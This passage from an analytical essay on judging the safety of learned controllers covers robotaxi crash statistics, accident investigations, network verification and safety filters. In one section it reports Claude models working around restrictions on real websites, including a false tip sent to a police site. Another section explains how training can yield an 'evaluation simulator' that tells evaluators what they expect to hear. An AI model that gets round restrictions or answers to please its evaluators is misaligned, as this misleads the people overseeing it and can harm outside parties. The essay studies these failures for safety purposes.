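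A written justification may therefore be least informative when the moral question is easy, since the model may not need reasoning to answer it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* also raises the possibility that sophisticated moral language is a superficial product of the training that makes models acceptable to users. One response is to check the text against the network's internal activity. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to do this by tracking how a model's computation develops across its layers. Such checks can't be applied to a driving network that outputs only a steering angle, because it produces no written justification.

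### Why rewarding true answers may not produce honest ones

Engineers might instead train a controller to answer questions about its surroundings. This is an instance of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a system to report what it has worked out about facts its developers can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee success.

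Imagine a robotaxi with cameras and laser sensors. After each drive, engineers ask whether anyone was standing near a parked van, check the answer against the video and reward the network if it was right. All the training drives take place in daylight, and the video always settles the matter. Two policies then earn exactly the same reward. If *Y* is the fact in question, *o* is everything the network observes and *e* is what the engineers can see, the policies are

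$$\text{honest: } \arg\max_y P_{\text{network}}(Y=y \mid o) \qquad \text{simulator: } \arg\max_y P(Y=y \mid e)$$

An honest network gives its own best estimate, while an evaluation simulator gives the answer the engineers would reach. At night, the lasers may detect a person whom the video doesn't show. An honest network would then report the person, but an evaluation simulator would report that no one is there, even though the engineers need the network's help in such cases.

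The theorem concerns training methods that do not distinguish between networks that perform equally well in training. Such a method may produce the simulator even if all the feedback was correct, provided the evaluators would make mistakes somewhere outside the training conditions. A companion theorem covers evaluators who make predictable mistakes during training. Under its assumptions, every network that performs as well as possible is a simulator, because reproducing the mistakes earns more reward than honesty.

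Several of the assumptions make the developers' task easier, namely that they and the network share the same concepts, that every question has a clear meaning, and that the network makes the best possible use of its information. The assumption of indifference is the most doubtful, because real training methods favour some networks over others, such as those that are easier to learn. Nobody knows whether this usually favours honesty. The theorem rules out certainty but gives no estimate of how often training would produce a simulator.

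The theorem also does not rule out feedback based on a network's internal activity, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a research direction. Engineers could, for example, reward the robotaxi only when its answer matched the output of a probe that detects people near the van. But such training can make the probe less reliable. Nadaf cites two attempts by other researchers to penalise unwanted internal features during training. Both failed because the models came to represent the unwanted trait in other ways.

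### Investigating one harmful movement

These methods could already help explain a single decision. For example, a kitchen robot might strike someone's hand while reaching for a mug. The network may never have represented the hand, or it may have represented the hand without this affecting the arm's movement, or the effect may have been too weak to stop the arm from reaching for the mug. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and we can't determine which is correct from a video of the accident.

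Suppose the engineers have a feature that is reliably active in other recordings when a hand is near the gripper. If it was inactive before the accident, the network probably failed to detect the hand. The engineers could then replay the scene in simulation with the feature switched on. If the arm swerves, the network needs better detection, perhaps through training on more images of hands in that posture. If the arm doesn't swerve, better detection won't help, and the engineers should look at how the demonstrations taught the robot to move around people. They could also raise the feature's strength gradually until the arm swerves, which would measure the trade-off the network learned between reaching the mug and avoiding the hand.

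No one seems to have published an investigation of this kind for an injury, and the concepts Ahmed and colleagues tested describe the robot's position, movements and surroundings. Such an investigation would also measure the trade-off without justifying it. If the arm gave way only at three times the feature's normal strength, people would still have to decide whether that was acceptable.

It is much harder to show that something had no influence. If the injured person suspected that the robot was less careful around dark skin, the engineers would have to rule out the influence of every combination of features that might encode skin colour. They would do better to run the controller on thousands of pairs of images that differ only in skin colour and compare the resulting movements, which doesn't require looking inside the network.

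## What operating records and rare accidents can prove

Engineers can also judge a controller from outside by counting how often it harms someone in ordinary use. Unlike staged tests, an operating record doesn't require anyone to guess which situations the controller will meet. But serious accidents are rare, so a clean record may only mean that the controller hasn't been running for long.

### The rule of three

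Suppose a robotaxi has the same small probability *p* of killing someone on every mile, independently of every other mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would be a one-in-twenty piece of luck:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so taking logarithms gives

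$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about three in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a far tighter bound than Hoeffding's general bound on test scores, but it applies only if there have been no failures.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a company would need them to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years.

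A record of 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. One death raises the bound to about 4.74/*n* and the required distance to 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about 96 deaths, because chance typically moves a count of *k* rare events by about √*k*, and 1.96/√96 is 0.2. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a company could make the equivalent claim about injuries after 3.9 million miles without one.

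### Old miles and new software

The rule of three assumes that *p* is the same on every mile. Strictly speaking, miles driven before a software update are the record of a different controller. If a fleet drives four million miles a week and gets a new release every six weeks, each release drives 24 million miles before it is replaced. If nobody dies in those miles, the rule's upper bound on that release's death rate is 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than eleven times the human rate.

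Throwing away all the old miles seems too strict when an update changes very little. If engineers can show that an update multiplies the risk by at most *c*, then *n* clean miles with the old release limit the new one's rate to

$$p_{\text{new}} \le c\,p_{\text{old}} \le \frac{3c}{n}$$

The value of *c* has to come from tests of the new release or from an understanding of what the update changed, because miles driven on the old release can't supply it, however many there are. It is hard to understand what an update changed in a neural network, since retraining on a few hundred examples can change its behavior in situations the examples don't cover.

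### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. But the record isn't free of deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistical test of deaths, so it compares injuries and airbag deployments.

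The human benchmark comes from police records of crashes in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, and Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo's count of its own crashes includes every injury crash in which another vehicle or a person touched a Waymo that was moving or stopped in traffic, whoever was at fault.

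On this comparison, Waymo's cars were in about 182 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the 1,023 or so expected with average human drivers. They were in 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected with human drivers. The table gives the main types of injury crash. Its 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the published counts and treat the human benchmark as exact, so they allow only for chance in Waymo's own numbers.

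| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90% to over 99% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
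| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Waymo's cars had no single-vehicle crashes that set off an airbag, where human drivers would have had about 54. Waymo reports this as a 100% reduction, but by the rule of three, zero events are compatible with a true average of up to three, so the record supports a reduction of at least 94%.

The results have also been steady. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found the same 96% reduction in intersection injuries after 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87–99%. Waymo has released many software updates since then, so the steady results are some evidence that updates have not usually made the cars much more dangerous, although an average over many releases can hide a dangerous one.

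### Criticism of the comparison

Most of this research comes from Waymo, so outside comparisons are valuable. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published one. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The Waymo figure is about twice the company's injury rate, so it must include many crashes that hurt nobody. The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin was an exception. The IIHS isn't entirely independent of Waymo, since Waymo's page quotes the IIHS's research chief under the heading of research partners.

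Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Companies must tell the regulator about even light contact, while many human crashes are never recorded, so analysts have to decide which crashes to compare and how to correct for the missing ones. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's advantage shrinks only from 82% to 74%. The airbag comparison, which uses no such correction, also shows an 82% advantage.

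*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses an independent method that doesn't require mileage. It compares the mix of crash types for each company that reports to the regulator with the mix for human drivers. If one type of crash declines faster than crashes overall, its share of the total falls. In Waymo's published counts, for example, intersections account for 39% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but only 8% of Waymo's. The crash mix is consistent with the mileage studies, but it can't show that a company's cars crash less often, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

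Insurance claims are another check, and they partly reflect fault. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the average car explains little of the difference.

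The choice of human drivers is a more serious problem. The benchmark includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Those people do cause crashes, so it is the right benchmark for measuring Waymo's effect on overall road safety. But a robotaxi mostly replaces a paid driver, and a passenger choosing between them would want to know how it compares with a sober professional driver. Waymo says that public data don't allow that comparison across a wide range of outcomes. A partial comparison is possible, since Chen and Shladover used Uber drivers as one of four groups in a 2024 study of San Francisco.

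These criticisms can reduce Waymo's advantage but probably can't remove it. The benchmark would have to overstate the human injury rate by a factor of more than five to account for the whole difference. There is good evidence that these cars, on these streets, injure fewer people than average human drivers do. That evidence doesn't cover snow, since none of the cities gets much, or freeways, which the comparison leaves out.

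### Who bears the remaining risk

An average can improve while some people gain very little. Suppose that 5 of the 93 expected pedestrian crashes would have injured a child and that 4 of the actual 7 did (the figures for children are invented). The overall reduction would still be 93%, but it would be 97% for adults and only 20% for children. This is worth checking because the research detectors missed children more often than adults. Waymo's figures can't show whether children benefit less, because Waymo classifies a crash by its worst injury and doesn't give the ages of the people hurt.

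The mix of crashes also changes who is at risk. Rear-end crashes make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but 48% of Waymo's. Waymo still has fewer of them in absolute terms, so people in nearby cars are safer than before. But a larger share of the remaining injury crashes comes from how the robotaxi and the traffic around it react to each other's braking. The driver behind, unlike the robotaxi's passenger, did not choose to use a robotaxi.

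Rare conditions hardly affect an average. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that might slow down for standing water on a faster road and then drive into it, according to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo issued another recall that year because its cars could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, in both cases Waymo restricted where or when its cars could drive while it worked on a repair. A fleet could have either fault and still have an excellent injury rate for years, because floods and closed freeways are a small part of its driving.

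On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child within two blocks of a primary school in Santa Monica, California. It was drop-off time, and NHTSA notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars were nearby. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to 6 before it hit the child, whose injuries were minor. In the table this would be one pedestrian crash. The ethically important decision came earlier, when the car chose a speed for a street where a child might step out from behind a parked car, and crash statistics don't record that decision unless it leads to a crash.

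### Uber in Tempe, 2018

One accident seldom establishes a rate, but a good investigation can show which part of a system produced the fatal decision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, did this after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs what the software did.

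The Uber car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, roughly 100 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and changed its classification several more times. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it never identified her as walking across the road. It predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along a lane. Uber's developers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crossing.

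The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. A rule written by Uber's engineers then delayed any response for one second, so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently. Another rule allowed full braking only if it could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, the car would sound an alarm and slow down gently.

Some arithmetic shows what those rules cost. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour, or 17.4 metres per second. At that speed it was about 21 metres away when it recognised the danger. With its maximum permitted braking of 7 metres per second squared, it needed

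$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{17.4^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 22 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. Braking at once couldn't quite have prevented the collision, but with ideal brakes it would have reduced the speed of impact to about 7 miles an hour, which people usually survive. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the true figure would be somewhat higher.

The part of the system that classified objects, normally a job for trained networks, failed badly. But people decided to discard the position history, delay the braking and withhold full braking when the car couldn't avoid a collision. Uber had also turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had cut the number of test operators in each car from two to one. The operator was watching a television programme on a phone. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's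 inadequate safety management as a contributing factor.

Uber's cars had driven about three million test miles when one of them killed somebody. If they had been as safe as average American traffic, the chance of a death in that distance would have been about 3%. This suggests that they were more dangerous, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because several companies were testing cars at the time, and people do this calculation only for the company whose car has killed somebody.

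### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

A law firm and a team of engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate published their findings in January 2024. The software had detected the collision but wrongly placed it at the side of the car, and it had lost track of the woman even though one camera still showed part of her body. The designers intended the car to clear the lane after a side collision. That rule is reasonable for most collisions, such as when two cars have scraped each other and are blocking traffic, but it relied on a perception system that had failed to locate the woman. Most human drivers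 who had just hit someone and could no longer see her would have stayed where they were and got out to look.

Cruise estimated in its recall report that an accident of this severity might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. At one such accident per 10 million miles, the chance of driving that far without one is e^(−0.5), or 61%, and at one per 100 million it is 95%. Cruise could therefore have learned almost nothing about this danger from a spotless record up to the day before. A test engineer who thought of the right test could have exposed it in an afternoon with a dummy under the car.

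The case also shows how much an operating record depends on the honesty of whoever keeps it. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise disputed that, but later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. Comparisons based on company reports are reliable only if such false reports are rare.

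### Waymo and the school buses

Injury statistics don't include bad decisions that injure nobody. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to pass such buses. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

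Waymo described the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had features that kept them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on past the extended stop arm to get out of the way.

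Companies usually train such predictors on recorded traffic, so the change was probably in a learned part of the system, though the filing doesn't say so. The ranking of the two duties was a matter of design. Getting out of a bus's way is a courtesy, while staying put protects children who may be crossing, but the software put the courtesy first until the repair reversed the order. The faulty predictions came with a new release, so Waymo couldn't have foreseen them from its older record, even though its cars had passed 100 million miles only a month before.

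Waymo installed the repair on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and recalled the software in December. The recall filing covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo believed the repaired cars did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). However, the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November. A letter from the district, quoted by Government Technology, describes a car that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. In December the district told CBS News that it knew of 20 incidents that school year. The NTSB also opened an investigation, which Education Week (2026) compared to the board's inquiries into plane crashes.

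One of the later incidents had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

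Here the software correctly stopped the car and sent the right question, but a person gave the wrong answer. A designer had chosen, however, to let a single "No" release the car when its cameras had given it reason to stop. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. If human drivers regularly do that, Waymo may well be right that its cars do better, but nobody can check without knowing how many stopped buses each group met. The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause.

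On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the repair was complete, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

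That majority could still be consistent with a large fall in the rate of incidents. The cars ran the faulty release for about eight school weeks, and more than thirty school weeks have passed since the repair. If the rate had stayed the same, about four in five incidents would have come after the repair. A bare majority would mean that the rate had fallen to roughly a quarter of its earlier level. The later incidents do show that the repair didn't end the behaviour. NHTSA now has to find out whether the repair failed or whether other faults, such as a remote assistant's mistake, explain those incidents.

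Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March. This is weak evidence too, since schools were closed for much of the summer and a citation depends on someone recording the car and reporting it. Counting encounters with stopped buses would be much better than counting months. To show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly passes fewer than one stopped bus in 2,000, Waymo would need about 6,000 recorded encounters without a failure. It could collect these from its own cameras and publish them.

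### Software agents on real websites

Software agents have no record comparable to Waymo's. They have no common unit of measurement like the mile, and there is no human benchmark for most of what they do. The best evidence so far comes from reports of particular incidents. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

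In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. The model chose to send it, but people had given an experimental agent access to the live internet and had not closely monitored what it did there. Fortune reported that the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic described the incidents' overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

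The delay matters for statistics as well as for the police. A car that hits someone usually leaves evidence, but a false message can go unnoticed. If monitors notice only a fraction *d* of an agent's harmful actions, the chance of a noticed failure in each task is *dp* instead of *p*, and *n* tasks without one give the bound

$$p \le \frac{3}{dn}$$

With perfect monitoring, 30,000 tasks without a noticed failure would limit the true failure rate to one in 10,000. If the monitors catch only one harmful action in ten, the same record limits the rate to one in 1,000. Anthropic's report proves that its models sometimes get round restrictions on real systems. Establishing how often they do so would also require a count of all the tasks and an estimate of the share of harmful actions that the monitors catch. Anthropic could estimate that share by planting harmful actions in the logs and seeing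 how many its monitors find.

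## Proofs, safety limits and fallback systems around a network

Monitoring finds a harmful action only after the controller has taken it. To rule out some actions in advance, engineers can try to prove that a network never selects them, or surround the network with simpler software that blocks them.

### Proving a property of a network

A provable property consists of a set of inputs and an output that the network must never give for any of them. A proof covers every input in the set, even if there are infinitely many, whereas a test covers only a sample.

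Imagine a tiny network that decides how hard a car brakes when it strays from the centre of its lane. The input *x* is the car's offset in metres, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). There are two hidden units, and the output *y* is the braking in metres per second squared:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The engineers want to prove that the car never brakes harder than 1.5. The method that needs the least computation is to bound the values layer by layer. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2, which is too loose a bound to prove the limit. It allows both units to equal 1 at once, which would require the car to be a metre to the right and a metre to the left at the same time.

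An exhaustive search checks each combination of active units separately. If *x* is zero or more, *h*₂ is 0 and *y* equals *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is zero or less, *h*₁ is 0 and *y* equals −*x*, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the property holds. If the limit had been 0.8, the search would have found a counterexample, such as *x* = 0.9.

A network with *n* such units can have 2ⁿ cases, so practical tools combine the two methods. They use bounds to find units that stay on or off over the whole input set, and split into cases only for the others. Even so, no known method is fast for every network.

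### The ACAS Xu networks

The classic application is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was large for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, ranging from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

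*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. One property is that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. It covers cases where the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and on a nearly opposite course, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. The tool proved this property for all 42 networks it checked, in just under eight hours. Earlier certification work had tested 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of tests could rule out a bad answer between the tested points.

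The proof covers only a narrow set of conditions. At those speeds the two aircraft would close the distance in less than a second, and the proof doesn't apply at 1,900 feet. It also covers only the advice. To prove that aircraft following the advice never collide, engineers would need a model of how the aircraft move.

The tool can find inputs that violate a property, but people have to decide whether the network or the property is wrong. One property stated that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The tool found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. Another counterexample exposed a real disagreement with the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining.

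Verification tools have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between 13 tools on 3,618 problems. The largest network in the contest, an image classifier, has 138 million weights, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. Vibecheck, the tool in second place, was written in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

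Every problem in the contest has a time limit and many go unsolved, so a network's inclusion doesn't mean that the tools can prove much about it. How hard a network is to verify depends on its type as well as its size. Most robot policies that follow spoken instructions are transformers, the design behind language models. The contest's benchmark for image-classifying transformers uses networks with two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, because full-sized ones are too hard to verify. OpenVLA, a widely studied robot policy, has seven billion weights, about 90,000 times as many.

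### Why pedestrians are harder than aircraft

Proving that a robotaxi never endangers a pedestrian would take more than larger and faster tools. The proof would have to cover every camera image in which somebody is in the car's way. To define that set of images by the brightness of their pixels, engineers would need a formula that recognises pedestrians without error, and with such a formula they wouldn't need a network for that task. ACAS Xu avoids this difficulty because its inputs are already distances, angles and speeds.

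One way round the problem is to start from a single photograph *x* and consider every image *x*′ that differs only slightly from it:

$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every pixel } i$$

The property is that the network gives the same answer for all of these images. In the transformer benchmark, ε is 1/255, one level on the usual brightness scale. A proof would show that noise this faint can't change the answer. But if a pedestrian in the photograph takes a step, many pixels change by far more than ε, and the proof no longer applies. A network can also satisfy the property and still be wrong, by overlooking the pedestrian in every one of these images.

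Engineers can also attach a second network that generates images. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A generator draws the camera's view from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values that vary the surroundings. The property to be proved can then refer to positions and angles. But the proof covers only images the generator can draw, so it omits a child stepping out from behind a parked car if the generator can't draw that scene.

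It is just as hard to specify which outputs to forbid. A steering angle that is safe at walking pace may be deadly at 30 miles an hour, and its effect depends on what the pedestrian does next. Someone also has to decide how much risk counts as endangering her, which is a moral question that can't be settled by formal verification.

### Fallback controllers and filters

Engineers can pair a network with a much simpler controller that takes over when necessary, so that they need to prove things only about the simpler one. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design in 2001. One of his examples was the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controls have a simpler backup based on those of the older 747. The network stays in control only while the backup could still bring the machine to safety. Some engineering standards call for limits of this kind.

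A ground vehicle's fallback system usually brakes to a stop, which is a good default but not always safe, for example on a railway crossing. Other fallbacks can also cause harm. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman during a manoeuvre meant as a safe response to a collision.

A filter can intervene earlier and more gently, by changing only the actions that would use up a safety margin too quickly. Let *h* be the margin, which is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The control-barrier condition permits an action only if

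$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where α is a positive constant. A large margin may shrink quickly, but a margin of zero may not shrink at all. A machine that starts with a positive margin therefore never crosses the limit, as long as the model of its motion is correct and some permitted action always exists. When the network proposes a forbidden action, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted one.

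Take a car driving at speed *v* towards a pedestrian who is standing *d* metres ahead. It must stop at least 2 metres short of her and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The margin is the distance that would be left after full braking:

$$h = d - 2 - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 5}$$

With *a* for the car's acceleration, the condition becomes

$$a \le 5\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

At 10 metres per second and a distance of 20 metres, the margin is 8 metres. If α is 0.5, the car has to brake at 3 metres per second squared or more, even if the network outputs a command to speed up. If the margin falls to zero, the car has to brake at its maximum of 5 metres per second squared.

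The calculation depends on *d* being correct. If the cameras place the pedestrian 3 metres too far away, the car could still be moving at about 3 metres per second when it reaches her. If they miss her, the filter lets the car drive on as though the road were empty.

### What a filter achieved in simulation

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, tested a filter that applies eight fixed checks to each proposed action, including checks on joint limits, the space the robot would sweep through and whether it could still stop afterwards. If no proposal passes, the robot stops, then tries backing up, then looks for new proposals and finally calls a person. The researchers, who work for a robot-control company, also trained a network to predict each proposal's risk and progress and to rank the proposals. The table gives the percentage of 600 simulated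 runs with each outcome.

| Set-up | Task completed | Collision | Robot stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54 | 18 | 12 |
| Policy with a simple collision check | 53 | 11 | 14 |
| Policy with the full filter | 55 | 4 | 17 |
| Learned ranking without a filter | 59 | 9 | 10 |
| Full filter and learned ranking | 62 | 3 | 9 |
| Full filter and random choice | 31 | 7 | 22 |

The full filter prevented most collisions but left the robot stuck more often. Adding the learned ranking made up for that by letting the robot choose the most promising permitted action.

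Zhong and colleagues prove that every action the robot carries out has passed the checks, however badly the learned parts perform. The robot still had collisions, and had them more often when it chose at random among actions that had passed. The proof depends on the software having an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings. It doesn't cover a transparent obstacle that the sensors miss, or a person who moves into the robot's path after the check.

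Zhong and colleagues chose a fixed check over a very large collision penalty in the ranking because a network that badly underestimates a risk can still rank a dangerous action first, whatever the penalty. The check removes that action regardless of the network's estimate.

Another approach uses safety limits only during training. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) trained a second network to estimate whether a robot could still stay safe from its current situation. If so, training rewarded only progress on the task, and otherwise it rewarded only a return to safety. Across five test environments, this reduced an average measure of how badly the robot broke its safety limits by 57% compared with the strongest earlier method. But the finished policy runs without a filter, so nothing blocks the unsafe actions that remain.

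### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A fallback controller could also take over whenever the network receives input unlike its training data. This requires a detector of unfamiliar input, and engineers have to choose how sensitive to make it. A sensitive detector misses little but often stops the machine unnecessarily.

In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) built such a detector for OpenVLA. They tested it on 500 ordinary starting scenes and 1,400 with altered lighting, camera angles, instructions or other features. It caught 84.6% of the altered scenes and gave false alarms on 6.2% of the ordinary ones. If one scene in 100 were unfamiliar, 10,000 scenes would produce about 85 correct alarms and 614 false ones.

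The detector caught every change of camera angle but only 61% of changes in the layout of objects. This gap is worrying because layout changes reduced safety most in the *ForesightSafety-VLA* tests. The detector had also learned from examples of all seven kinds of change, and a robot's developers can't collect examples of changes they haven't thought of. A simpler detector that had seen only ordinary scenes was noticeably worse at telling them from changed ones.

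OpenVLA completed its task in 751 of the 1,400 altered scenes, so stopping in every unfamiliar scene would have prevented many successes. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a second detector to predict failure from the robot's movements and the network's internal activity. Within the first 60 actions, it raised an alarm in 83.5% of the runs that later failed, but also in 50.7% of those that later succeeded. Using only the prediction at the sixtieth action reduced the false alarm rate to 12.5%, but also reduced the share of failures caught to 70.7%.

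A detector can lose much of its accuracy when the type of disturbance changes. In Mahato and Ren (2026), *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, a black rectangle over part of the camera image cut OpenVLA's successes from 57 in 100 runs to 17. A probe trained on such runs scored a step just before failure higher than an earlier step about 97% of the time. When the researchers displaced the image instead, this fell to 69%, where guessing would give 50%. The 97% is probably too high, because the training and test runs shared tasks and starting positions. On undisturbed runs, the probe averaged 3.32 warnings per run.

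Better statistics can't fully solve this problem. Conformal prediction is a method that sets an alarm threshold from earlier successful runs so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. It guarantees that rate only if new runs resemble the earlier ones. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested thresholds of this kind on a real robot arm, with clutter, new objects and reworded instructions. They scored the alarms with

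$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *P* is the share of alarms that were correct and *R* is the share of failures caught. For the policy π0, the average score over a range of thresholds was 0.41. Predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73, since well over half the runs failed. Adding deliberately altered runs to the detector's training and calibration raised the score to 0.54, which was still lower. It worked better for a related policy, π0-FAST, where the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81 and just beat the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

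A detector that always predicted failure would be useless, because the robot would never do anything. Frequent false alarms also reduce safety by encouraging engineers to weaken the response, as Uber's did with the one-second delay before braking.

### Arkin's ethical governor

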